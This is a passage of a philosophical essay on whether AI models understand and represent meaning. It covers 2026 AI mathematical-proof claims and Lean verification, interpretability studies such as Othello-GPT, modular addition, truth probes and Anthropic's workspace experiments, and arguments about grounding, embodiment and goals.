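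The claims of 2026 are different. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, which Erdős had posed in 1946. Larger claims followed, and they differ a great deal in how much anyone has checked:

| 2026 | Claim | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| August | Ten results on problems open for ten years or more | Lean accepts every step of all ten proofs |
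| September | A case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion | OpenAI reports a formal verification; independent assessment continues |
| October | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results; three manuscripts withdrawn |

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The word "sorry" marks a gap in a Lean proof, and Quartz (2026) reports that the files for the ten August results don't contain it. This is very strong evidence that the proofs are valid. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, and as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* notes, they also have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. Other groups have produced checked proofs too, including the start-up Axiom,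 which pairs readable proofs with Lean versions. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that journals have accepted some of Axiom's proofs.

The October manuscripts vary in quality. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty papers in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of them had a Lean proof. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the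 proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, were still unconfirmed when International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* described them, so it would be premature to use them as evidence.

Successes also need to be weighed against failures. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Willison (2026) pointed out that, for the August results, OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* is more informative because it gives the number of attempts. Its system tried 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, with a Lean proof for each. Solving 2.5% of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve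 is impressive, but it also shows that such successes are far from routine.

### Whether a proof shows abstraction

A checked proof is the best evidence for one kind of abstraction, applying known rules to unfamiliar cases. The solver must combine definitions and theorems in an order that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had written down. Even a model that only retrieved the pieces would have had to fit them together under exact logical constraints, which is close to what mathematicians mean by finding a proof. Unpublished work complicates this evidence. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas on the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the Navier–Stokes proof would be weaker evidence of what the model could do alone, even if every step were valid.

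Search also weakens the inference. In 1966 Lander and Parkin had a computer look for a counterexample to a conjecture of Euler's, and it found that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

The result was new and correct, but nobody thought the computer understood anything about fifth powers. It had tried numbers until some worked. A language model attached to Lean can similarly try one proof after another while Lean rejects the invalid ones. A model that produced a valid proof once in a thousand attempts would almost certainly find one within ten thousand.

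But blind search is very unlikely to find a long proof. If a proof has fifty steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are $10^{50}$ sequences to try. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts must choose its steps far better than chance, and it can only have learned to do so from other mathematics. So heavy search is a reason to think the model less reliable, but search alone doesn't explain its success. The amount of search also varies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the October results, whereas a large swarm of agents worked on Navier–Stokes.

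A proof is weaker evidence that a model has formed a general concept from instances, because much can be proved with concepts that other people have defined. Better evidence would be a new definition that unites scattered cases and that mathematicians then adopt. The writing in the October papers would make such ideas hard to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Human mathematicians also write badly about good ideas, so this doesn't prove that the ideas are missing. A model's choice of problems might be more revealing. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the October problems itself, since they were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked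 about this.

The ARC games test concept formation more directly, since the player starts without the relevant concepts and has only a few moves to form them. Heavy training matters more here, because Chollet's definition requires allowing for everything a system has already practised. Suppose a developer trains a model on a hundred thousand invented games and it then masters a new one in twelve moves. The model has a general skill, as a chess master does after decades of practice, but it has drawn on far more experience than those twelve moves. People also have years of experience with objects, and often with video games, so a fair comparison would have to allow for that too.

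Neither the games nor the proofs can show that a model grasps a universal in Aquinas's or Ross's sense. A theorem about all triangles covers every triangle, including the thin ones that the image classifier failed to recognize, and a machine can now produce such theorems. Ross would reply that the theorem's generality belongs to what mathematicians understand by it. He could point to Lean, which checks that every step follows, though few people would say it grasps triangularity. His opponents can answer that Lean only checks the steps, while the model had to find them. But for Ross, finding them would still be a physical process, and so would fit more than one rule.

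## What is found inside the models

A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a language model worked it out or copied it from its training data, but the model's internal computations might help. Researchers can examine these computations in more detail than anyone has managed with a human brain. They can record every number a neural network computes, change some of the numbers partway through, and see how the output changes. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, so many of the clearest results concern small networks trained on tasks whose rules the researchers already knew.

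### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs on the board, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on who holds which squares, and a single move can flip discs in several directions.

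Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The network received only lists of moves, written in 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square where a player can move, with no description of the board, the disc colours or the rules. In new games its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It can't have memorised the games, because a second network did almost as well when trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

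The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, they altered its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions now matched the legal moves for the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had made no difference. It made even fewer errors on altered boards that no legal game could produce, although its training data included none.

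Simple probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, had done badly in this study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, found that this was because the researchers had looked for black and white discs, while the network sorts discs into "mine" and "yours", relative to whoever moves next. A black disc therefore changes category every turn. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that simple probes for these categories were right more than 99% of the time from the fourth layer on. So when a probe fails to find a concept, the network may still have the information in another form.

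*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a story. In it, you are playing Othello when a voice outside starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. You look outside and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would conclude that the caller was keeping track of the game.

The comparison is fair, except that a program generated Othello-GPT's training games, so no physical board or discs were involved. The model's internal states track positions in a game, and would fit any other game with the same structure equally well. The experiment shows that a network can learn the hidden structure behind a sequence of symbols, which Bender and Koller's octopus supposedly couldn't do. It leaves open how a state could be about one physical thing and not another.

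### One board or many local rules

Millière and Buckner say Othello-GPT appears to have a world model in a minimal sense, because its internal states mirror the structure of the board and its success depends on them. They also report evidence that it has no single consistent method for tracking the board and relies on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local and sometimes conflicting rules. One such rule might be that a square is a legal move if the disc to its left is the opponent's and the next one along is the player's own.

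Othello's own rule for capturing discs applies to one line of squares at a time, so local rules alone are not a sign of shallowness. Shallowness depends on whether the network's rules are consistent with one another for every position.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests for a network's implicit world model. They explained that legal moves are weak evidence of one. If players drop discs into seven columns that each hold a thousand, a program that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full, yet it has no information about the board. They therefore checked whether a network treats two move sequences alike when they lead to the same position and differently when they don't.

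Othello-GPT did well on both tests when trained on random games. A version trained on championship games did badly, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced it into unexpected moves. Random play reaches many positions that experts avoid, so these results suggest that coherence depends heavily on the training data. Millière and Buckner instead cite the study as evidence for the bag of heuristics.

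Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, the networks almost always produced a possible route. The researchers then replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones, as if a driver had met a detour:

| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
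| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The figures are the share of routes that remained possible. Probes could read the current intersection from the first network's activations 91% of the time, so a successful probe doesn't guarantee a usable map. Even the second network often treated two routes to the same place differently, and the map researchers drew from its directions contained streets with impossible orientations. These scores depend partly on the probability threshold above which a turn counts as one the network accepts. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) therefore proposes testing networks with adversarial sequences, which avoids such a threshold.

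In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether networks use what they have learned when they take up a new task. They gave Othello networks further training on small tasks that depended on the board. When a network had to reproduce the board itself, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The network seemed to have recovered enough of the board to predict moves, which was all its original training had rewarded.

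The same study trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the positions of planets almost perfectly. After further training to predict gravitational forces, the forces it predicted followed no sensible law, and the best-fitting formula differed from one sample of solar systems to another. This is good evidence that the network hadn't learned Newtonian mechanics. But Kepler also predicted orbits without Newton's law, and his thoughts were still about planets, so the network's failure to learn the law doesn't show that it has no representation of planets.

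Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the original finding in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The models also learned similar features of it. This makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of one network, though a network can learn a layout without being able to use it for every new task.

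### Adding by turning a dial

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 30, for example, the answer is 17. The transformer trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those and got nearly all the others wrong, but after much longer training it got the others right too.

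The method the model had learned resembles turning a hand around a dial with 113 marks. Suppose the hand starts at mark 0 and moves 14 marks for each unit. To add 100 and 30, it first moves 1,400 marks, which is twelve full turns and 44 marks. It then moves 420 marks, which is three full turns and 81 marks. The 44 and 81 marks add up to 125, or one full turn and 12 marks, so the hand stops at mark 12. The answer is 17, because that is the only number from 0 to 112 that takes the hand to mark 12.

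The network represents positions on the dial by their sines and cosines, and combines them using the rule

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and a similar one for sines. Given $a$ and $b$, it then scores every possible answer $c$ by how closely the two hands agree:

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of marks per unit. One dial isn't enough, because some wrong answers leave the hand right next to the correct mark. The network used five, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit. Two of them already separate the candidates for 100 + 30:

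| Possible answer | 14 marks per unit | 35 marks per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | 0.345 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.008 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing each of the five frequencies from the network's calculation, which made its answers worse. Removing the other frequencies slightly improved the answers. The network had therefore learned a rule from examples and could apply it to pairs that were not among them. However, schoolchildren don't add this way, and other researchers later found that networks of a slightly different design learned a different method for the same task.

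### Whether the algorithm rules out quus

The network's answers to its training pairs also fit a rule like quus, such as "add, but answer 5 for any pair outside the training set". The algorithm rules this out, because the same rotations handle every pair and no part of the network tests whether a pair was in the training set. The algorithm also distinguishes the finished network from an earlier stage of training, when it produced the same answers to the training pairs by memorization. Knowing the algorithm therefore narrows the candidate rules far more than knowing the answers alone.

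A defender of Ross could reply that the description idealises what the network does. The network's scores only approximate cosines, and it outputs 17 because 17 scores highest. Infinitely many exact functions lie within the margin between 17 and the other answers. Kripke's point about broken adding machines also applies here.

The labels are a further difficulty. Suppose the symbol "3" stood for $4^3$ instead of 3, "5" stood for $4^5$, and so on, with every power replaced by its remainder after division by 227. Multiplying powers of 4 means adding their exponents, and with these labels the match is exact, so the same network, with the same algorithm and weights, would be multiplying. Ross's defenders can say that the network was adding only because of the labels people chose.

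A naturalist can answer that the labels and the training are part of the network's history. The reported algorithm also strengthens the appeal to selection. Training penalized large weights, and an extra component to detect unfamiliar pairs would probably have increased that penalty without improving any answer. Training therefore selected a general mechanism rather than a list of separate answers, and that mechanism gives 17 for 100 + 30 whether or not the pair was in the training set. Ross's defenders will still appeal to functions that match the mechanism only until some distant date, which no measurement can rule out.

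### Procedures that ignore the content

Arithmetic is a special case, so researchers have also looked for general procedures in tasks closer to reasoning. Yiwei Wu and colleagues, including Millière, trained a transformer in 2025 on short programs like this one:

```
k = 4
t = k
m = 9
r = t
r = ?
```

The answer is 4, because r takes its value from t and t from k. Early in training, the network used shortcuts, such as favouring values near the top of the program. It later learned to follow the chain. Millière and Buckner report that the researchers changed the network's activations to show that certain attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) followed the structure of the program whatever the names and values of the variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a neural network couldn't do this without implementing a symbolic system. This network may implement such a system,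 at least for a narrow task.

Yukang Yang and colleagues found something similar in 2025 in language models that had trained on ordinary text, including a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. They used patterns of arbitrary words. After "dax fep dax" and "wug lim wug", for example, "tok bem" should continue with "tok". The models appeared to do this in three stages:

1. Heads in the early layers represent each word by its role, so that "tok" becomes A and "bem" becomes B.
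2. Heads in the middle layers work out from the examples that the next role is A.
3. Heads in the later layers find the word that has role A and produce "tok".

When the researchers replaced the activity in the second stage with activity from prompts that followed the pattern A B B, the models shifted towards answering "bem". Disabling the heads also made the models worse at the task. These results are evidence that the models use a rule that doesn't depend on particular words, though the rule is very simple.

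Geonhee Kim and colleagues studied how language models, mainly GPT-2 from 2019, complete syllogisms. Given "All A are B" and "All B are C", the model should conclude that all A are C. B occurs in both premises, so the model is prone to repeat it. The researchers found a circuit that suppresses B, which makes C the more likely answer whatever the letters stand for. Other attention heads, which carry common knowledge, interfered with this circuit. Millière and Buckner report that this knowledge can override the circuit when the logical conclusion is unbelievable. Such interference may explain some of the content effects that models share with people.

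In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares across English, French and Chinese affect its answers. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in each language. Shared features in the middle layers represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, while separate features represented the language of the answer. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" changed the answer to a word like "little" in each language, and replacing "small" with "hot" changed it to "cold". The model's concept of smallness seems to be partly independent of any one word. The researchers said their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples may not be typical.

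### Looking for beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that most research on the insides of models finds concepts, such as the concept of war, and misses attitudes towards claims, such as believing there is a war or wanting there to be one. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* describes his proposed remedy, a log of a system's goals and judgements over time. An entry might record that a chess program wants to win and gives a certain move an 80% chance of winning. He thinks a complete log is impossible but a partial one is feasible.

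Researchers looking for beliefs in language models have mostly tried to find an internal state that differs between sentences a model treats as true and those it treats as false. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for such a state to be like a belief, which Millière and Buckner list as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy requires the state to track the truth reasonably well. Coherence requires that if it marks "Lima is in Peru" as true, it marks "Lima is not in Peru" as false. Uniformity requires the same way of reading the state to work across subjects, such as geography and chemistry. Use requires the model to rely on the state to produce its answers.

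Levinstein and Herrmann tested two popular kinds of probe, and both failed badly. Probes trained on simple statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes might have learned, for example, that "Lima" goes with "Peru", a pairing that appears in both a statement and its negation.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found a better explanation, and a better probe. In several open models, the activations for a sentence fitted this pattern:

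$$\text{activation} \approx \text{average} + t\,\mathbf{g} + t\,p\,\mathbf{q}$$

Here $t$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ separates true sentences from false ones of both kinds, whereas the effect of $\mathbf{q}$ reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the combined direction $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{q}$. On negated ones, its reading is proportional to

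$$t\,(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{q})\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{q}) = t\,(|\mathbf{g}|^2 - |\mathbf{q}|^2)$$

so it gets the answer backwards whenever $\mathbf{q}$ is the longer vector. Training on both kinds of sentence lets a probe pick out $\mathbf{g}$, which then works for simple negations and for new topics.

This is some evidence of coherence and uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had already found evidence of use when they showed that moving a model's activations along a similar direction could make it label false statements as true. These states may still track what people generally say is true. Researchers could test this with common mistakes, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory, in models that give the right answer when asked.

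Degrees of belief are even harder to measure. Millière and Buckner cite Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street's objection that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a degree of belief is confidence in a claim. A model might give "Paris" a low probability only because it was about to begin its answer with "The".

### Concepts that a model can put into words

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines intermediate steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. For each word-sized token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later, on average over a thousand passages. This gave them a direction for each token, such as "spider" or "ant".

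Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt. When they replaced only the "spider" component of the activations with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

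Swapping the unspoken step, "spider", worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses "spider" to work out the number, rather than the direction for "spider" just containing some "8". In another test, the researchers swapped a planned rhyme. The model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and "fight" was already represented inside the model at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. Millière and Buckner had noted that there was no evidence of Othello-GPT playing out future moves.

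The same swap of "France" for "China" also made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. They worked most often for countries and least often for numbers. A concept that many processes can use resembles what conceptual role theory describes. But the failures show that these directions capture the model's concepts only in part, and the method misses any concept that doesn't correspond to a single token.

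The most puzzling result for theories of belief involved passages in Spanish. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" and asked about the passage, the model said it was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

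The model's answers to questions suggest that it believed the passage was in French, but its writing suggests that it didn't. The researchers infer that some tasks depend on a small set of widely available representations, while routine ones, such as continuing a text, can bypass them. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for report and deliberate reasoning in the brain. People show similar splits, as when an experienced typist can't say where the letters are on the keyboard. We can still ascribe beliefs to the typist, but it helps to say which of her abilities they explain. An interpretationist could do the same for a model, without expecting all its behaviour to fit the beliefs ascribed to it.

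Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, but replication by other groups would be more valuable. In the study, Anthropic takes no position on whether the workspace involves any experience.

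### Which positions this evidence can test

The states for "spider" and "France" come close to the implicit beliefs about words that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a speaker must have. If researchers find such states for enough words, the premise that language models have no such beliefs will be false. Krzanowski's claim that models lack any representation of meaning can be tested in the same way.

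The evidence also counts against the view that transformers can only match patterns. But a model that has a general procedure may not use it on a particular problem. Researchers would learn more from looking inside a model as it answers the altered cowboy riddle than from another accuracy score, because they could see whether it counts the days or retrieves the original answer, that the horse is called Friday.

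According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on why training kept that state, so examining the finished network is not enough to determine the content. Researchers can study this history in small networks by saving copies of the network during training, as Nanda and Wu did. With commercial models, usually only the developer has those copies.

The lens used to find "spider" identifies a state by its connection with a *word*. A sceptic about grounding can therefore accept the leg-counting experiment and still say that the model links "spider" with "8" without thinking about any animal. One could reply that reference passes to the model through human language, or that training can select states for tracking the world, but either reply relies on a theory of meaning rather than on the experiment.

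Searle could accept every result, because he denied that a program's causal pattern would explain meaning even in a human brain. If all original intentionality comes from consciousness, a complete map of a model's causes would show whether the model has original intentionality only if it also showed whether the model was conscious.

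## Whether senses, a body or goals would make the difference

Searle thought that connecting a camera to his Chinese Room would only give the man inside more symbols. Harnad, by contrast, maintains in *Language writ large* that a machine could acquire the capacity to connect words to things through the senses and movement, though language models completely lack it. Other critics think a machine would also need goals, or something to lose.

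Senses, action and goals can occur separately. A security camera takes in light but doesn't act on it, and a factory arm that repeats one fixed movement acts without sensing anything. Neither has goals of its own. Late in his life, Stephen Hawking could see and had many goals but could hardly move.

### What a model can learn about the senses from text

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with ratings by four language models. Seven of the rating scales, such as how exciting or pleasant a thing is, didn't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part. The models at first replied that they had no body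 and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each thing in these ways.

The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no good evidence that the model agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily action.

Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. The table shows some of the correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 means that the model put the words in the same order as people did and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. Several of the figures come from an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

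| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the thing is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much they experience it by moving their legs or feet | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely linked to sight in people's ratings. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Performance on touch improved too, and Xu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from pictures may carry over to related senses.

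The companies have published little about how these models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that images caused the improvement. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later text model, did about as well as GPT-4 in their study, so more text or better training may achieve much of what they credit to images. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience is already embedded in language. If a great deal is, a model that learns from text still gets some of that experience indirectly, from what people wrote about what they saw and felt.

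The models in that study are now old, but a newer study found a different gap. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns such as "justice". People often mention feelings and inner states, but the models mentioned these much less and produced more verbal associations. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better. When the researchers asked directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch and so on, the best model reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people.

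So the models contain a good deal of information about how abstract words relate to experience, but they don't bring it up unprompted as people do. That may be a difference in habit, since an assistant that has learned to be informative might answer "justice" with "law" where a person remembers being cheated. The figure of 0.97 also compares groups, and an individual would presumably agree less with the average.

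Even a large gap in ratings would be weak evidence about intentionality. A model that underrates how much people use their legs in gardening has a false view of gardening, but that is still a view about gardening. Someone who doubts that the model's states are about anything needs a different argument.

### People who have never seen colour

People blind from birth can learn a lot about colour. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about why things have the colours they do. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, note that many also associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites an experiment in which blind and sighted adults gave almost the same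 judgements of how similar words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning.

Blind and sighted people's concepts don't match perfectly. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which both groups agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. This resembles the models' behaviour with abstract nouns, since they also have knowledge that they don't use unprompted.

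Language models can also learn about colour from language. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT-4 sorted the same numerical colour codes into different categories in Russian than in English, a difference that must have come from the languages. GPT-4's training included images, so it may not have learned about colour from text alone. GPT-3 was trained without images, yet it extended the words for north and east to south and west. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gave models descriptions of thousands of objects and asked for the matching words. It concludes that predicting language is enough to produce concepts organised much like people's.

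A blind person who says that fire engines are red has said something true about red, although she doesn't know what red looks like. Most people would say she lacks an experience, but that her word "red" still has meaning. Unlike a language model, however, she can hear, touch and move, and she learned to talk among people who pointed things out and handed them to her. Her case shows that a thinker can do without a particular sense if she has others, but it leaves open whether a thinker could do without all of them.

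Chalmers took up that harder question in a 2023 address, "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?" He argued that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything. It might do mathematics, for instance, or reflect on its own existence. If such a being is possible, thinking doesn't require sensing, and a language model's lack of senses isn't enough to show that it can't think.

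An empiricist will ask where the pure thinker got its concepts. Chalmers's argument requires only that such a being could exist, however it came about, and it is hard to see a contradiction in a mind that can think about the number seven without having senses. But thoughts about numbers are the easiest case for him. A thought about Lima seems to need some connection to Lima, whether through the senses or through other people's words. A pure thinker alone in the universe would have neither, though a language model does have other people's words. Chalmers's argument also removes only one reason for saying that models can't think, and gives no reason to say that they do.

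*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters if the representations of models with and without sensory input don't measurably differ. This is a good rule for psychologists who want to explain how people behave, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks, as Putnam argued about the word "water", that reference depends partly on what lies outside the thinker.

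Many current models accept images and sound, so critics can no longer simply object that models have only ever received words. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, answers that text still dominates. He cites studies in which models describe things that aren't in the picture because they rely on what usually goes with the words in the question. This weakness is real but varies in degree. Researchers can test for it by changing the picture and checking whether the answer changes in the right way. If it does, the model is using visual information; otherwise, it is guessing. People also see what they expect to see, though usually less often.

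### Acting and getting results

Suppose a software agent writes a program to sort a list of dates, runs it, and gets an error message because one date has no year. The agent then corrects the program based on the file, not on anyone's opinion of the answer. If training can give a model's states the function of tracking the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, training on results like this one avoids the problem of raters rewarding their own mistaken beliefs.

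Action can also reveal causes. Someone who only watches a control panel may notice that a light and a pump always come on together. If she presses a switch that turns on the light and the pump stays off, she learns that the light doesn't drive the pump. GPT-6 Astra apparently learned in a similar way how objects in the ARC games behaved, although it had no body. To find out how much acting helped, researchers could compare Astra with a model that only saw recordings of another player's moves.

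A deployed model usually doesn't retain what it learns from its actions. Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) gives an example from Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland's book *The Emergent Mind*. A user tells a chatbot that Jane's sister Mary has a new baby named Allen, and the chatbot can then identify Allen's aunt. After the conversation closes, no record of the sentence remains in the model. Some systems save conversations externally and retrieve them later, and Suri grants that it is unclear whether such a system then reasons or merely looks up the answer.

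In 1998, Clark and Chalmers imagined a man called Otto who has lost his memory and writes everything in a notebook. When he looks up the address of a museum and sets off, he is thinking about the museum. A model's poor memory is therefore a much weaker reason to deny that its states are about anything during a conversation than to deny that it learns as people do.

Training a language model to control a robot gives it a body. RT-2, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, treats a robot's movements as tokens, so one model can produce both words and motion. When its developers asked which object would serve as an improvised hammer, it chose a rock. In that case, knowledge learned from text and pictures guided the model's movements. People who think a body matters for understanding would also expect moving to improve the model's grasp of words like "hammer".

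Xu and colleagues give some reason to think a body would help. The models they tested did badly on the motor scales, and they point out that damage to the parts of the brain that control movement impairs people's processing of action words. They look forward to models with sensors and robotic bodies but tested none. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one by letting it control a robot and the other on written descriptions of the same movements, then compare them on actions new to both.

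*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of how people experience words through the body. A model can evidently learn to give such ratings without having a body, so better ratings alone wouldn't be enough to show that a body had made the difference.

### Whether a machine has to care

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about what it takes to understand stories. For example, a reader has to understand shame to know why a man who has betrayed his friend can't face him at a funeral. Haugeland thought that only a being that cares what sort of person it is could understand things like shame.

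Language models can now explain the man's behaviour at the funeral well, so Haugeland's followers have to say that a model can explain it without understanding it, because the model doesn't care. They may mean that it doesn't feel anything about shame. That is probably the most natural reading, but it turns the argument into a version of the claim that meaning requires consciousness, with the same difficulties. Or they may mean that caring is working towards some results and away from others. In that sense, a software agent that tries six ways to fix a program already cares a little, and so does a chess computer that protects its king.

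A further problem for the view that understanding requires caring is that a severely depressed patient may not care about anything, including herself, but still understands her doctor's questions. One could reply that she learned what the words meant when she did care. But if caring is only needed somewhere in the history of her concepts, a language model might also meet the requirement, because its words come from people who cared a great deal.

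Haugeland's argument is stronger for shame than for thought in general. Fully understanding shame plausibly requires having cared about one's own conduct, but it is much less plausible that one must care about something to think that seven is prime or that a file is missing a year.

### Whose goals they are

Suri and McClelland think that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". Science and Culture reports their view that the goals belong largely to the designers, who choose the training data and rewards. In people, by contrast, goals organise planning and reasoning, sometimes over a decade or more. The philosopher Jay Richards argues that machines will always be tools for human purposes, but Suri thinks engineers could one day build goal systems into them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic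 tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, although its objectives still come from human design and use.

People's goals also come from outside them. Natural selection made people get hungry and want company. A baker's daughter may want to run a bakery because her parents brought her up to want it, and nobody concludes that the wish belongs to her parents. Dennett makes the same point about machines with his example of a robot whose owner built it to guard her frozen body. So having an outside source doesn't make a goal someone else's.

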